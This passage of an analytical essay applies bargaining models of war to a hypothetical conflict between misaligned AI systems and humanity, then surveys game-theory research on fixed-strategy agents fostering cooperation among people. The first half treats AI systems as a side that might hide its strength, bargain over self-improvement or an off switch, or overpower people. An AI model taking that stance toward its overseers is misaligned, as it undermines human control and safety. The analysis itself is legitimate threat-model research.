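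The lower starting point is more dangerous because people are more likely to win a war against a weak opponent and because a weak opponent has less to offer them. If D is the rise in power, p2 − p1, war occurs when D > p1 + cA + cH. People lose D by waiting. The AI side can compensate them by giving up the share that its present strength would earn it, which is about p1, and peace saves the costs of fighting, cA + cH. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore leads to war, while an equally large rise from 0.3 to 0.7 may not.

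Neither side in this model is mistaken or unusually aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later.

Peace in the second case is also less secure than the table suggests, because it requires the AI side to take no more than 0.7 in the second period, when it could press for 0.8. Fearon assumes that the rising side makes all the offers and takes as much as it can. On that assumption, people in the two-period game fight whenever p2 is more than twice p1, so the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 also leads to war. War can therefore happen even when the inequality does not rule out peace.

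A longer future makes peace harder to keep, because concessions in one period can't make up for a long decline in power. If a third period follows in which the AI side's chance of winning is still 0.7, people get 2.0 by fighting today and at most 1.7 from peace. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove that if both sides are patient enough and suffer war's losses only once, any foreseeable rise in power rules out lasting peace. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything from then on, which makes peace easier to keep. If that fraction is a tenth, very patient players fight over a sudden rise of more than about 0.11.

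An advantage to striking first can also remove the bargaining range. Suppose the AI side would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first and 0.35 if people did. If fighting costs each side 0.1, the AI side will hold back only if its share is at least 0.5, but people will hold back only if that share is at most 0.45.

### Would the two sides agree on who is stronger?

Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). As in his work with Salib, he assumes the AI systems are misaligned and roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks three causes of war are especially likely in this case: disagreement about who would win, sudden shifts in power, and a lack of shared conventions for limiting a war once it starts.

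The two sides may disagree about the AI side's chance of winning. If the AI side puts it at a and people put it at b, no division satisfies both when a − b > cA + cH. For example, if cA and cH are both 0.1, estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 rule out a deal.

Goldstein gives many reasons why AI strength is hard to measure. A multiple-choice test score is a poor guide to the odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war against AIs. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to software, and developers have little insight into how their systems form plans. But as Goldstein recognises, this difficulty alone would not make the two sides disagree, since they might be equally uncertain. Fearon argues that fully rational opponents with the same information would reach the same estimate. For such rational opponents to go to war, one side must know something it can't credibly reveal.

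His example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. The Russians would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the war plan to convince them would have ruined it. An AI system that had found a way into a country's military networks would face a similar problem, because once it proved it had access, people could close the gap.

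Baliga and Sjöström work out how much private information is compatible with peace in a simple game where each side either attacks or holds back. A fully peaceful equilibrium exists only if the combined cost of war is at least half the total amount by which the two sides' hidden strengths could shift the odds. If war costs each side 0.1, that total can be at most 0.4.

Goldstein adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, and that people may be too confident because they can't imagine AI systems as real opponents. Both are plausible guesses about how the two sides will think, but neither follows from a model in which everyone reasons correctly. His point about bluffing does follow from such a model, because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is.

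### Will power arrive in jumps?

In the model, a large, foreseeable rise in AI power can cause a war. Whether such a rise will happen is an empirical question. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect one: performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as AI models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems.

This evidence is about capability, while p is the chance of winning a war. Goldstein's warning about test scores applies here too. A jump on a benchmark may barely change the military odds, and a steady improvement could change them abruptly if it crossed some threshold.

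A jump in power that nobody expects can't cause a preventive war. Suppose people think the AI side's chance of winning a war will either stay at 0.1 or jump to 0.7. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, people prefer to attack only if they think the jump is more likely than not. Unpredictable progress could therefore make a preventive attack less likely if people underestimate what is coming, or more likely if they assume the worst.

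### Limiting a war that has begun

Goldstein's argument about conventions concerns how far a war escalates. He represents the choice with these payoffs:

| Conduct of the war | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

This is a stag hunt, and restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to show it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with *focal points*, options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. In war, a focal point can be a coastline, the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, or the line between soldiers and civilians. These limits work best if both sides have something similar to lose.

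AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein fears that this asymmetry would prevent the two sides from reciprocating restraint, and that a war would tend to become total.

Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble here, because they could talk. But talk may not be enough, because a side with hostile plans would make the same promise, as in the contract game. A stronger objection is that the two sides could create new focal points. Goldstein himself mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a "price list", which for AI might match each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. None of this follows from the bargaining model, and the claim that focal points will be missing is a guess about what AI systems will own and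 value.

### Slower growth

Goldstein would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and restrict the use of AI to improve other AI systems. Both measures would lower p2. If the AI side starts at 0.1 and the costs of war total 0.2, people have no reason to attack in the two-period game as long as p2 is at most 0.4. The AI side might want such a limit too. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength or giving some of it away, since this may prevent an attack.

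The limit on the AI side's growth has to last, however. Suppose the AI side rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and stays there for a third period. The rise is well below the two-period limit, but people get 2.6 by fighting today and at most 2.5 from peace. If the AI side instead stays at 0.1 for two periods and reaches 0.3 only in the third, people can get up to 2.8 from peace.

Rivalry among people makes such limits harder to keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to states racing to build superintelligence, and identifies the commitment problem as the greater danger. A state that slows its AI systems to keep them manageable may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

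### Transfers in stages

In the derivation above, power grows regardless of the deal. The deal can also make power grow, if what one side concedes makes the other stronger. A large concession may then be impossible even though a series of small ones would work.

Bargaining can fail when each concession makes the other side stronger, as one of Baliga and Sjöström's examples shows. Suppose the AI side holds a tenth of all resources, and its chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Because each transfer also improves its prospects in a war, the AI side would stay at peace only with a share of at least 0.67. People would rather fight now than let that share rise above 0.64, so no single transfer satisfies both sides.

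Now suppose people can hand over a little in each round, and the AI side can commit to keeping the peace until the next transfer. If both sides value the next round at 90% of the present one, and war costs each side a tenth of the total value of all rounds, the AI side's share rises from 10% to 17%, 24%, 29% and so on, approaching 67%. People end up with less than they would have accepted in a single deal, but they hold more in the earlier rounds. Each transfer raises p by too little to outweigh the costs of war.

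This method fails when a small transfer greatly increases one side's power, as control of a mountain pass might. Goldstein argues that a right to self-improvement allows no obvious compromise, because even a limited right shifts power. But this method may allow one if people can grant the right in small enough steps. An off switch may be harder to divide into steps, since it either works or it doesn't.

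### Verification

Inspections and better tests bring the two estimates, a and b, closer together. They do not by themselves change p2 − 2·p1, and they could even prompt an attack by revealing that a rise is coming. They help with a commitment problem only indirectly, because enforcing a limit on growth requires measuring it.

Either side may also have reasons to refuse inspection. Baliga and Sjöström observe that a country may prefer to hide how well armed it is, because being unarmed invites exploitation and being well armed looks like a threat. An AI side that expected people to attack if they found it weak but growing would have the same reason for secrecy.

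Permanent vigilance is also expensive. In another of Powell's models, a state that could deter its rival forever may still choose war, because winning would free it from the cost of staying armed. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Cheaper monitoring of AI systems would weaken this motive for war.

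### Keeping war costly for the stronger side

The last remedy raises cA, which in the two-period model is the cost to the AI side of a war fought after it has grown strong. The cost to people of a war today is cH. If the AI side's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the remedy works only if the two costs total at least 0.5. With cH at 0.1, cA must be at least 0.4.

Losing trade with people, or their work, can be part of this cost, but only if the AI side still needs them after it has grown strong.

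Raising people's costs of fighting would also deter them from attacking today. But if those costs stayed high in the second period, the AI side could demand up to p2 + cH, which would leave people in a weaker bargaining position. Raising the AI side's costs doesn't have this drawback for people, because it lowers the smallest share the AI side will accept.

Fearon also considers a case in which the declining side can bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands. Its bargaining position would then not weaken, and it would have no reason to attack now. People could try to bind themselves this way, for example with defences that respond automatically, but these might also start a war by mistake.

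### A side too strong to bargain with

A common objection is that a vastly superior AI system would not need to bargain. Goldstein accepts that his analysis does not cover this case, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. As the gap in strength grows, the stronger side's losses from war shrink towards zero. If the AI side would win with probability 0.99 and lose 0.5% of the total by fighting, a bargaining range still exists, but people can get at most 1.5% of the total.

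The best reply is that AI systems would have to pass through lower levels of strength first, and people could see what was coming. If p2 is 1 and costs are 0.1 each, the inequality implies war today unless the AI side already has at least a 40% chance of winning. The prospect of an unbeatable opponent is therefore most dangerous while people can still win. This reply works only if such a period exists and lasts long enough for the two sides to make and keep agreements. Goldstein thinks the range of roughly comparable strength is wide, but that is also an empirical guess. Beyond that range, people's share would depend mainly on what the AI systems wanted, whereas Goldstein was looking for institutions that keep the peace whatever they want.

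## Adding agents with fixed behaviour to a population that copies success

In the bargaining models, the AI systems act together as one side. Many newcomer agents will instead meet people one at a time, for example as drivers or traders, and nobody will negotiate for the whole group. The simplest models of these encounters assume that each agent always follows one fixed rule, while people copy whoever does well. Agents can then affect people by changing what cooperators and defectors earn and by giving people another example to copy. Whether a model lets people copy agents can greatly change its conclusions.

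Suppose agents make up a share z of the population, and a share y of the people cooperate. The population is *well-mixed*, meaning everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In each one-shot game, the probability q that a person's partner cooperates is (1 − z)y + z if the agents always cooperate and (1 − z)y if they always defect.

### How agents change payoffs

Assume first that people copy only other people. In the *donation game*, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The earlier prisoner's dilemma table is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 added to every payoff. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, a cooperator earns bq − c on average and a defector earns bq. Adding agents that always cooperate raises q, but this increases both payoffs equally, so defectors still earn c more. People benefit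 from the agents' help but have no more reason to cooperate than before.

In the stag hunt, agents can change which choice has the higher payoff. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is better when q is above two thirds. If every person defects, q equals z, so agents that always cooperate can lead everyone to cooperate once they make up more than two thirds of the population. Fewer agents are needed if some people already cooperate. When agents are half the population, cooperation spreads as long as more than a third of the people cooperate at the start.

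The snowdrift game works the other way round. Take these payoffs:

| Snowdrift game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 20 | 7 |
| Defect | 23 | 0 |

Cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting when the overall cooperation rate q is below 0.7 and a lower payoff when q is above 0.7, so a population of people settles at a cooperation rate y* of 0.7. If agents that always defect then join and make up a share z of the population, the share of people who cooperate, y, rises until the overall rate, (1 − z)y, is back at y*. The new share is y*/(1 − z), up to a maximum of 1.

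| Agents in the population | People who cooperate | Total cooperation | Average payoff of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 16.1 |
| 30%, always defect | 100% | 70% | 16.1 |
| 50%, always defect | 100% | 50% | 13.5 |
| 30%, always cooperate | 57% | 70% | 16.1 |
| 80%, always cooperate | 0% | 80% | 18.4 |

With 30% defecting agents, every person cooperates, but total cooperation is still 70%, and all of it comes from people. Their average payoff is still 16.1, because cooperating and defecting earn the same when q is 0.7. Adding more defecting agents lowers people's payoff. People do best in the last row, where none of them cooperates and the agents do all the cooperating. The share of people who cooperate is therefore a poor measure of how well they do.

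*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports all three patterns. The agents cooperate with a fixed probability φ, and the paper's formula for the mixed equilibrium amounts to y = (y* − zφ)/(1 − z). Setting φ to 0 gives y*/(1 − z), as above. In the numerical examples, one cooperating agent for every two people is enough to tip a stag hunt towards cooperation, and four defecting agents for every ten people make all the people cooperate in a snowdrift game. These results come from the replicator equation, under which people copy only other people.

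Guo and colleagues call it a collapse of cooperation when cooperative agents lead every person to defect. In the payoff table above, this collapse leaves people better off. It may still be worrying, since people who rely on agents to cooperate could lose the habit of cooperating themselves. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, raise this concern about a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When the risk of loss is high, very cooperative agents endanger cooperation among the people in the group.

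### Samaritan agents as examples to copy

The results change if people can also copy the agents. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) study this case in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*. Their *Samaritan agent* always cooperates. People copy by the Fermi rule and may compare themselves with an agent.

In a large population playing the donation game, the result follows from comparing two flows. Defectors become cooperators by copying a cooperating person or an agent, at a rate proportional to (1 − y)[(1 − z)y + z]. Cooperators become defectors by copying a defecting person, at a rate proportional to y(1 − z)(1 − y). Cooperators always earn c less, so under the Fermi rule the chance of copying one is smaller by a factor of e^(−βc). The flows balance when

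y = z / [(1 − z)(e^(βc) − 1)],

or everyone cooperates if this exceeds 1. With c = 1, the outcome depends heavily on β, the intensity of selection:

| β | People who cooperate when 20% of the population are Samaritan agents | Share of agents at which everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 92% |

The last column is the threshold 1 − e^(−βc). Booker and colleagues derive an equivalent threshold, but their printed simplification contains an algebraic error that makes the threshold fall as β rises.

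The formula does not depend on the benefit b. Samaritan agents give people no reason to cooperate, and a defector who copies one copies someone who earns less. The agents affect cooperation only through people who ignore or misjudge the difference in payoffs. When β = 0, people ignore payoffs entirely and end up cooperating exactly as often as the agents do, in any game and however few agents there are.

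This also explains why Guo and colleagues get different results when they let people copy agents. If people respond strongly to payoffs, agents hardly affect cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and defecting agents still increase it in the snowdrift game. If people respond weakly, cooperative agents increase human cooperation in all three games.

A low β better describes people who can't see what others earn, or who have little at stake, than a society that is cautious about change. Booker and colleagues interpret it as the latter, a slow-moving society, but at β = 0 a person copies someone chosen at random half the time, which isn't cautious. A society that resisted change would copy less often whatever the payoffs, and in this model that would slow the process without altering where it ends. Since only the product βc matters, doubling the cost of cooperating has the same effect as doubling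 β.

*Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds a case in which people can tell agents from humans. Cooperation increases if people ignore the agents' payoffs. In the calculation above, with β = 2.5 and 20% agents, the share of people who cooperate would rise from 2% to 15% if people copied agents regardless of their payoffs. Whether people would copy machines in this way is an empirical question, and one experiment with 1,152 participants gives some reason for doubt. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated as much with agents as with other people only when the agents had a fair persona, not a cooperative one.

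### Discriminatory agents

A *Discriminatory agent* predicts what the person will do and does the same. The prediction might be based on the person's reputation, and Booker and colleagues assume it is always right. A cooperator who meets such an agent earns b − c, and a defector earns 0. A cooperator also earns b − c against a Samaritan agent, but a defector earns b.

A person never sees a Discriminatory agent do anything different from what they do themselves, so there is nothing to copy. The agent works only through payoffs. In a large population, a cooperator earns b[(1 − z)y + z] − c and a defector earns b(1 − z)y. The difference is bz − c, so cooperating pays better if

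z > c/b,

however many people are cooperating already. With b = 2 and c = 1, the agents must outnumber the people. If b is 5, they need to be only a fifth of the population.

Booker and colleagues also give formulas for small populations, which compare how easily cooperation and defection each take over. For 100 people, with b = 2 and c = 1, these are the smallest numbers of agents for which the population spends more time in universal cooperation than in universal defection:

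| β | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 102 |
| 1 | 58 | 102 |
| 2.5 | 414 | 102 |

The required number of agents is the same for both types when the strength of selection, β, is about 1.4. Stronger selection doesn't reduce the number of Discriminatory agents required, but it increases cooperation when there are more than that number. With 110 Discriminatory agents, the population cooperates about 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and over 99.9% of the time at β = 2.5. A larger benefit, b, does reduce the number required, to 52 when b is 3.

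The Samaritan column probably understates the effect of Samaritan agents. The formulas assume that a population of defectors changes only when somebody spontaneously tries cooperating, but under the model's copying rule a defector can also copy a Samaritan agent at any time. Once everyone cooperates, there is no defector left to copy. Without spontaneous changes, a population with even one Samaritan agent must therefore eventually reach universal cooperation and stay there, though at high β this could take far longer than any period of practical interest.

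### Agents that mirror people in groups

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) finds a similar contrast between unconditional and conditional agents in groups. In its game, each of five players may pay 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all five. A player who pays in gets back r/5 of their own contribution, so they lose by contributing unless r is at least 5. But whenever r is above 1, all five are better off if everyone contributes than if no one does.

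Hintze and Adami simulate 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Higher-scoring players leave more descendants, and nobody copies the agents. They replace a share ρ of each player's four partners with agents and compare three policies. When the agents must always contribute, the players still don't contribute unless r is about 5. When players control the agents around them, they make the agents contribute and keep their own money. Only the third policy, in which agents copy the player, makes contributing profitable at lower values of r.

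The reason is that a player who contributes under this policy also brings in contributions from 4ρ agents on average. The return on paying 1 is then r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so contributing pays if r is at least 5/(1 + 4ρ). For a player with k partners, the condition is

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

If half the partners are agents, the threshold falls from 5 to 1.67, and if all of them are, it falls to 1 and the dilemma disappears. The simulation results match the formula.

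The size of this effect depends on how the study scores the game. In each round only one central player receives a payoff, and all the agents in the group mirror that player. In a real group, several people would decide at once, and an agent couldn't mirror all of them. Suppose each agent copies one person in its group at random. In a group of five with h people, each person then influences (5 − h)/h agents on average, and the return on contributing 1 is r/h. Mirroring still helps in this case, but much less. With three people and two agents, r must be at least 3 instead of 1.67 for a person to recover their contribution.

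### Mistaken predictions

Discriminatory and mirroring agents must know what a person is about to do. Suppose a Discriminatory agent misjudges people with probability ε, whether they cooperate or defect. A cooperator then receives b from it with probability 1 − ε and a defector receives b with probability ε. Counting payoffs alone, cooperation pays better if

z > c / [b(1 − 2ε)].

With b = 2 and c = 1, agents that are wrong 10% of the time must make up 62.5% of the population, instead of the 50% required if they made no errors. If they are wrong 25% of the time, no number of them is enough. Larger benefits allow more errors. If b rises to 5, agents that are wrong 10% of the time need to make up only 25% of the population.

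Reputation is the obvious basis for prediction, but people often disagree about who deserves a good one. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. An onlooker who thinks well of Bob will think badly of Ann and may refuse to help her, which can make the onlooker look bad to others. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models this problem. People in the model hold private opinions of one another and sometimes get a reputation wrong. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those they think well of, and people copy strategies that do well.

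Pires and Santos then add an artificial agent that follows a fixed strategy and can also misremember reputations. It can increase cooperation under most of the social norms they study, even if people meet it in only a small fraction of their interactions. It also makes cooperators and defectors easier to tell apart by reputation, so people more often recognise a refusal to help as justified. This result is more hopeful than the formula above because the agent only has to bring people's opinions closer together, rather than supply most of the rewards for cooperating.

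The result assumes that all copies of the agent share the same opinions, as they might if they used one database. If the database were wrong about someone, every copy would be wrong too. Whoever controlled it would also have great influence over whom people chose to help.

Inferring a partner's intentions can be harmful in repeated games. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) simulates a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reverses a player's intended move. Inferring what the other player meant to do raises an agent's payoff against partners who reciprocate, but lowers it against partners the agent could have exploited. When both players infer intentions and mistakes are frequent, their misreadings become correlated and cooperation can fail.

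### Owners and costs

The formulas above leave out an agent's owner, who might care what it earns. When a Samaritan agent meets a person, it earns by − c on average. With b = 2 and c = 1, it makes a loss if fewer than half of the people cooperate. At β = 1, in a population with 20% Samaritan agents, only 15% of people cooperate and the agent loses about 0.7 per meeting, so somebody would have to subsidise it. A Discriminatory agent that predicts perfectly earns y(b − c), so it never makes a loss.

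But an owner could earn still more by reprogramming the agent to defect against cooperators, which earns b instead of b − c. One agent among thousands has almost no influence on how people behave, so each owner would be tempted to do this, and the owners would face their own prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 55% of the population are Discriminatory agents, a little above the 50% that cooperation requires. If the owners of one agent in ten switch to defection, the share drops to 49.5% and people do better by defecting too. A single company that owned all the agents would have less reason to cheat, since it would bear the consequences.

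Ownership matters even more for Hintze and Adami's mirroring agents, which help only because they pay for their own contributions. If players had to pay for the agents that mirrored them, contributing would cost 1 + 4ρ and return r(1 + 4ρ)/5. It would then be worthwhile only if r were at least 5, the same threshold as without agents.

Booker and colleagues compare the Discriminatory agent to a bystander who punishes cheats. Among people, such punishment is itself a dilemma, because the bystander gives up some payoff to punish and gets nothing in return. The comparison works only if the agent's refusals, and the information behind them, are free. Recent models of public incentives include such costs. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) uses the same copying rule to look for the cheapest mix of rewards and punishments that achieves a given level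 of cooperation. In *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (2026), a government pays bonuses from a limited budget and must also pay to identify the cooperators. People who expect a bonus and don't get one become less likely to cooperate. If people came to expect rewards from Discriminatory agents, a cut in funding could have the same effect.

### Agents that leave or change

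All these models assume fixed behaviour, and real agents are less likely to meet this assumption than any of the others. Developers update their agents' software, and some agents learn from results. In the donation game, an agent that learned from its own payoffs would learn to defect if its choices didn't affect its partners' choices. Lo and Zhao drop the assumption and let the AI systems in their model evolve too.

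The effect of removing the agents depends on the game. If Discriminatory agents leave a donation game, people go back to defecting because its payoff is again c higher than that of cooperating. In the snowdrift game, people return to their earlier mixture of cooperating and defecting. The increase in cooperation lasts only in the stag hunt, where universal cooperation among people is an equilibrium. An operator could therefore withdraw the agents from a stag hunt once enough people cooperate for cooperation to spread without them.

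In the stag hunt, reprogramming the agents to defect is a more serious threat than withdrawing them. If x is the level of cooperation above which cooperating gives the higher payoff, agents that always cooperate can establish universal cooperation when z is above x, and agents that always defect can destroy it when z is above 1 − x. In the earlier stag hunt, x is two thirds, so agents making up 40% of the population could destroy cooperation but couldn't establish it without help. In Guo and colleagues' example, x is one third, so the same 40% could establish cooperation but couldn't destroy it. Cooperation is risk-dominant when x is below 1/2, which is also when establishing it takes fewer agents than destroying it. An operator can then deploy enough agents to establish cooperation without giving whoever later controls them the power to destroy it.

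## Placing agents inside a social network

In a well-mixed population, a cooperator's help goes to people who are no more likely than anyone else to cooperate. But most people deal mainly with the same neighbours, colleagues and friends, and often copy their behaviour. When someone copies a cooperating neighbour, the two help each other. Cooperators therefore form clusters and receive much of the help that other cooperators give. Researchers call this effect *network reciprocity*. It can sustain cooperation without added agents, and placing agents in the network can strengthen or disturb it.

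### When the network is enough

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), studied the donation game on networks in which everyone has k neighbours. Each person makes one choice for all their neighbours, so a cooperator pays kc in total and gives each neighbour b. At each step, a randomly chosen person drops their behaviour and copies a neighbour, with a preference for neighbours who earn more. In a large network where this preference is weak, selection favours cooperation if

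b/c > k.

The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who both neighbour the person about to copy someone. The cooperator loses kc by helping its k neighbours, and the defector loses nothing. The cooperator also has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than the defector because of clustering, which is worth b. The cooperator does better if b is greater than kc. With four neighbours each, the benefit to the person helped must be more than four times the helper's loss.

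Simulations fit the rule well on lattices and random networks, and slightly less well on networks with a few highly connected people. But the rule depends on how people copy each other. If they can also keep their own behaviour when its payoff is high, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that b/c must exceed k + 2. If people with high payoffs instead pass their behaviour on to a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation.

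For years, experiments found that people cooperated no more on fixed networks than in shuffled groups. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used benefits too small to meet the rule for cooperation, which requires the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) to exceed the number of neighbors each person has (k). They placed 1,163 people on rings and set both b/c and k to 2, 4 or 6. In the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, cooperation stabilized and cooperators formed clusters. In the other six, cooperation kept falling. It also fell when players changed places every round, even if b/c exceeded k.

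This is good evidence for the rule, although the games lasted only 15 rounds and two earlier experiments that met the condition had not found stable cooperation. People also may not behave as the theory assumes. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* notes that many people cooperate when enough others do, regardless of their own payoff, and that people can also learn from their neighbours that free-riding is profitable.

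### Agents at random positions

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) adds agents to this model. Each position in the network holds an agent with probability p and a person otherwise. An agent gives a neighbouring person αC if that person cooperates and αD if they defect. The agents never change, and in the main version of the model people copy only other people.

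A short calculation gives the same thresholds as the paper's longer one. Of a cooperator's k neighbours, one is the person about to copy someone. On average, (k − 1)p of the others are agents and (k − 1)(1 − p) are people. A cooperator still gains b from having one more cooperating neighbour, and now pays c only for neighbours who are people. Dealings with agents are worth αC − αD more to a cooperator than to a defector. Cooperating therefore pays better if

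b − c[1 + (k − 1)(1 − p)] + (k − 1)p(αC − αD) > 0.

Solving for p gives the minimum share of agents:

p > (kc − b) / [(k − 1)(c + αC − αD)].

Fu and colleagues examine Neutral agents, which give nothing to anyone (αC and αD are both 0), and Discriminatory agents, which reciprocate. The formula also covers Samaritan agents. The last column uses the values from the paper's simulations, k = 4 and c/b = 0.286 (a benefit of 3.5 and a cost of 1).

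| Agents | αC | αD | Minimum share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | b − c | 0 | ((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1) | 5% |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | ((c/b)k − 1)/((c/b)(k − 1)) | 17% |
| Samaritan | b − c | b | No share is enough | – |

In the example, a cooperator without agents gives up 4 and gains 3.5, a shortfall of 0.5. Replacing one of their other three neighbours with a neutral agent reduces what they give up by 1. A Discriminatory agent does the same and also adds 2.5 to the cooperator's advantage, a total improvement of 3.5, so fewer Discriminatory agents than neutral ones are needed. A Samaritan agent adds nothing to this advantage, as in a well-mixed population, so the original condition, b/c > k, is unchanged.

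In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, Discriminatory agents would have to make up 29% of the population. The network in the example lowers this threshold so much because b/c is only slightly below k. The network's advantage shrinks as people have more neighbours. With 50 neighbours each, the thresholds are 27% for Discriminatory agents and 95% for neutral ones.

Neutral agents promote cooperation because they reduce the number of people a cooperator has to help, as if k were smaller. This works only if the agents neither give nor accept help. If people lost c by helping an agent that gave nothing back, αC would be −c and no share of agents would be enough.

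### Why the best share is in the middle

Passing the threshold only means that cooperation is more common than defection in the long run. To find the best share, Fu and colleagues simulated networks of 800 positions with four neighbours each. Cooperation among people was highest when agents held between 40% and 50% of the positions, with the best share lower for Discriminatory agents than for neutral ones. The paper's formula gives these long-run levels of cooperation for the same settings:

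| Agents in the network | With neutral agents | With Discriminatory agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 55% | 78% |
| 50% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 55% | 73% |

Cooperation is highest when the share of agents is far above the minimum, but the last agents add little. With Discriminatory agents, going from none to 20% raises cooperation by 27 percentage points, and going from 20% to 40% adds only 9 more. Someone who had to pay for the agents would probably stop well before 40%. Even with the best share of Neutral agents, people still defect 44% of the time.

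Too many agents undo the benefit because behaviour spreads only when people copy other people. Someone with several human neighbours can prefer to copy one who earns more, but someone with only one human neighbour copies that neighbour whatever they earn. As agents fill the network, more people are in this second position, and the level of cooperation drifts back towards the 50% expected from chance alone. In the formula, too many agents weaken selection for cooperation but don't turn it into selection for defection.

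Agents also break up the clusters that cooperators need. On a random network where each position has four neighbours, people split into small, unconnected groups once agents hold more than two thirds of the positions. Cooperation that takes hold in one group then cannot spread to the others. Fu and colleagues report that their formula becomes less accurate when agents outnumber people, so its values for very high shares of agents are only rough estimates.

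### What the thresholds leave out

The thresholds hold for weak selection. In the simulations, a neighbour who earns 1 more, a person's payoff from one mutual cooperation, is only about 0.2% more likely to be copied. Larger networks or stronger selection would move the levels in the table further from 50%. Real people may care much more about what they earn, and the approximation behind the formula fails under strong selection.

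Simulations with other assumptions give less encouraging results. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024), bots that always cooperate reduced cooperation among ordinary players on a lattice when clustering alone would have sustained it. When clustering was not enough, their cooperation stayed below 10% even if half the players were bots. But when players could randomise between cooperating and defecting, the bots almost always helped. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) finds that bots can maintain cooperation under strong selection, but that in some settings they crowd out clusters of cooperators and reduce cooperation.

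The level of cooperation in the model is also a long-run share of time, as in Traulsen and Hauert's calculation. A level of 78% means that the population spends about 78% of the time with nearly everyone cooperating and the rest with nearly everyone defecting. A rough calculation suggests that, at the rate of spontaneous change used in the simulations, the population switches about once every 20,000 decisions per person, or about once every 55 years if people reconsidered once a day. A society that began with everyone defecting could therefore wait decades for any benefit, even with the best share of agents.

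Fu and colleagues also extend the model to let people copy the agents, so the agents influence people by example as well as by changing payoffs. When payoffs matter this little, the example could easily have the larger effect. If people ignored payoffs and copied neighbouring people and agents alike, even a few Samaritan agents would eventually bring a connected network to full cooperation, as they would a well-mixed population. But if the agents only affected payoffs, no number of them would be enough. The thresholds above therefore apply only if people don't copy the agents.

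Random placement is a further simplification, because agents with more neighbours affect more people. Fu and colleagues also simulated agents run by large language models, some at highly connected positions. The agents followed a generous policy, followed a harsh one or always cooperated. These simulations again had a minimum and a best share of agents, which depended on how strictly the agents responded to defection. But the people were still simulated and followed fixed copying rules.

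### Bots in networks of people

Several experiments have put simple bots into networks of real people. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), 24 players, each with five neighbours, decided how much to contribute to a fund shared with those neighbours. In some games, a computer played four of the positions and always contributed everything. People next to one of these cooperators gave more than people in games without them. People next to two gave less than those next to one, apparently because they saw an opportunity to free-ride. The effect didn't reach people two steps away.

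In Fu and colleagues' model, the reason to avoid too many agents is that surplus agents leave people with too few others to copy. The experiment adds another reason, because generous agents tempted people to contribute less even though the network still had five people for every computer player. It also suggests that Samaritan agents can influence people through what they do, whatever their effect on the difference in payoffs.

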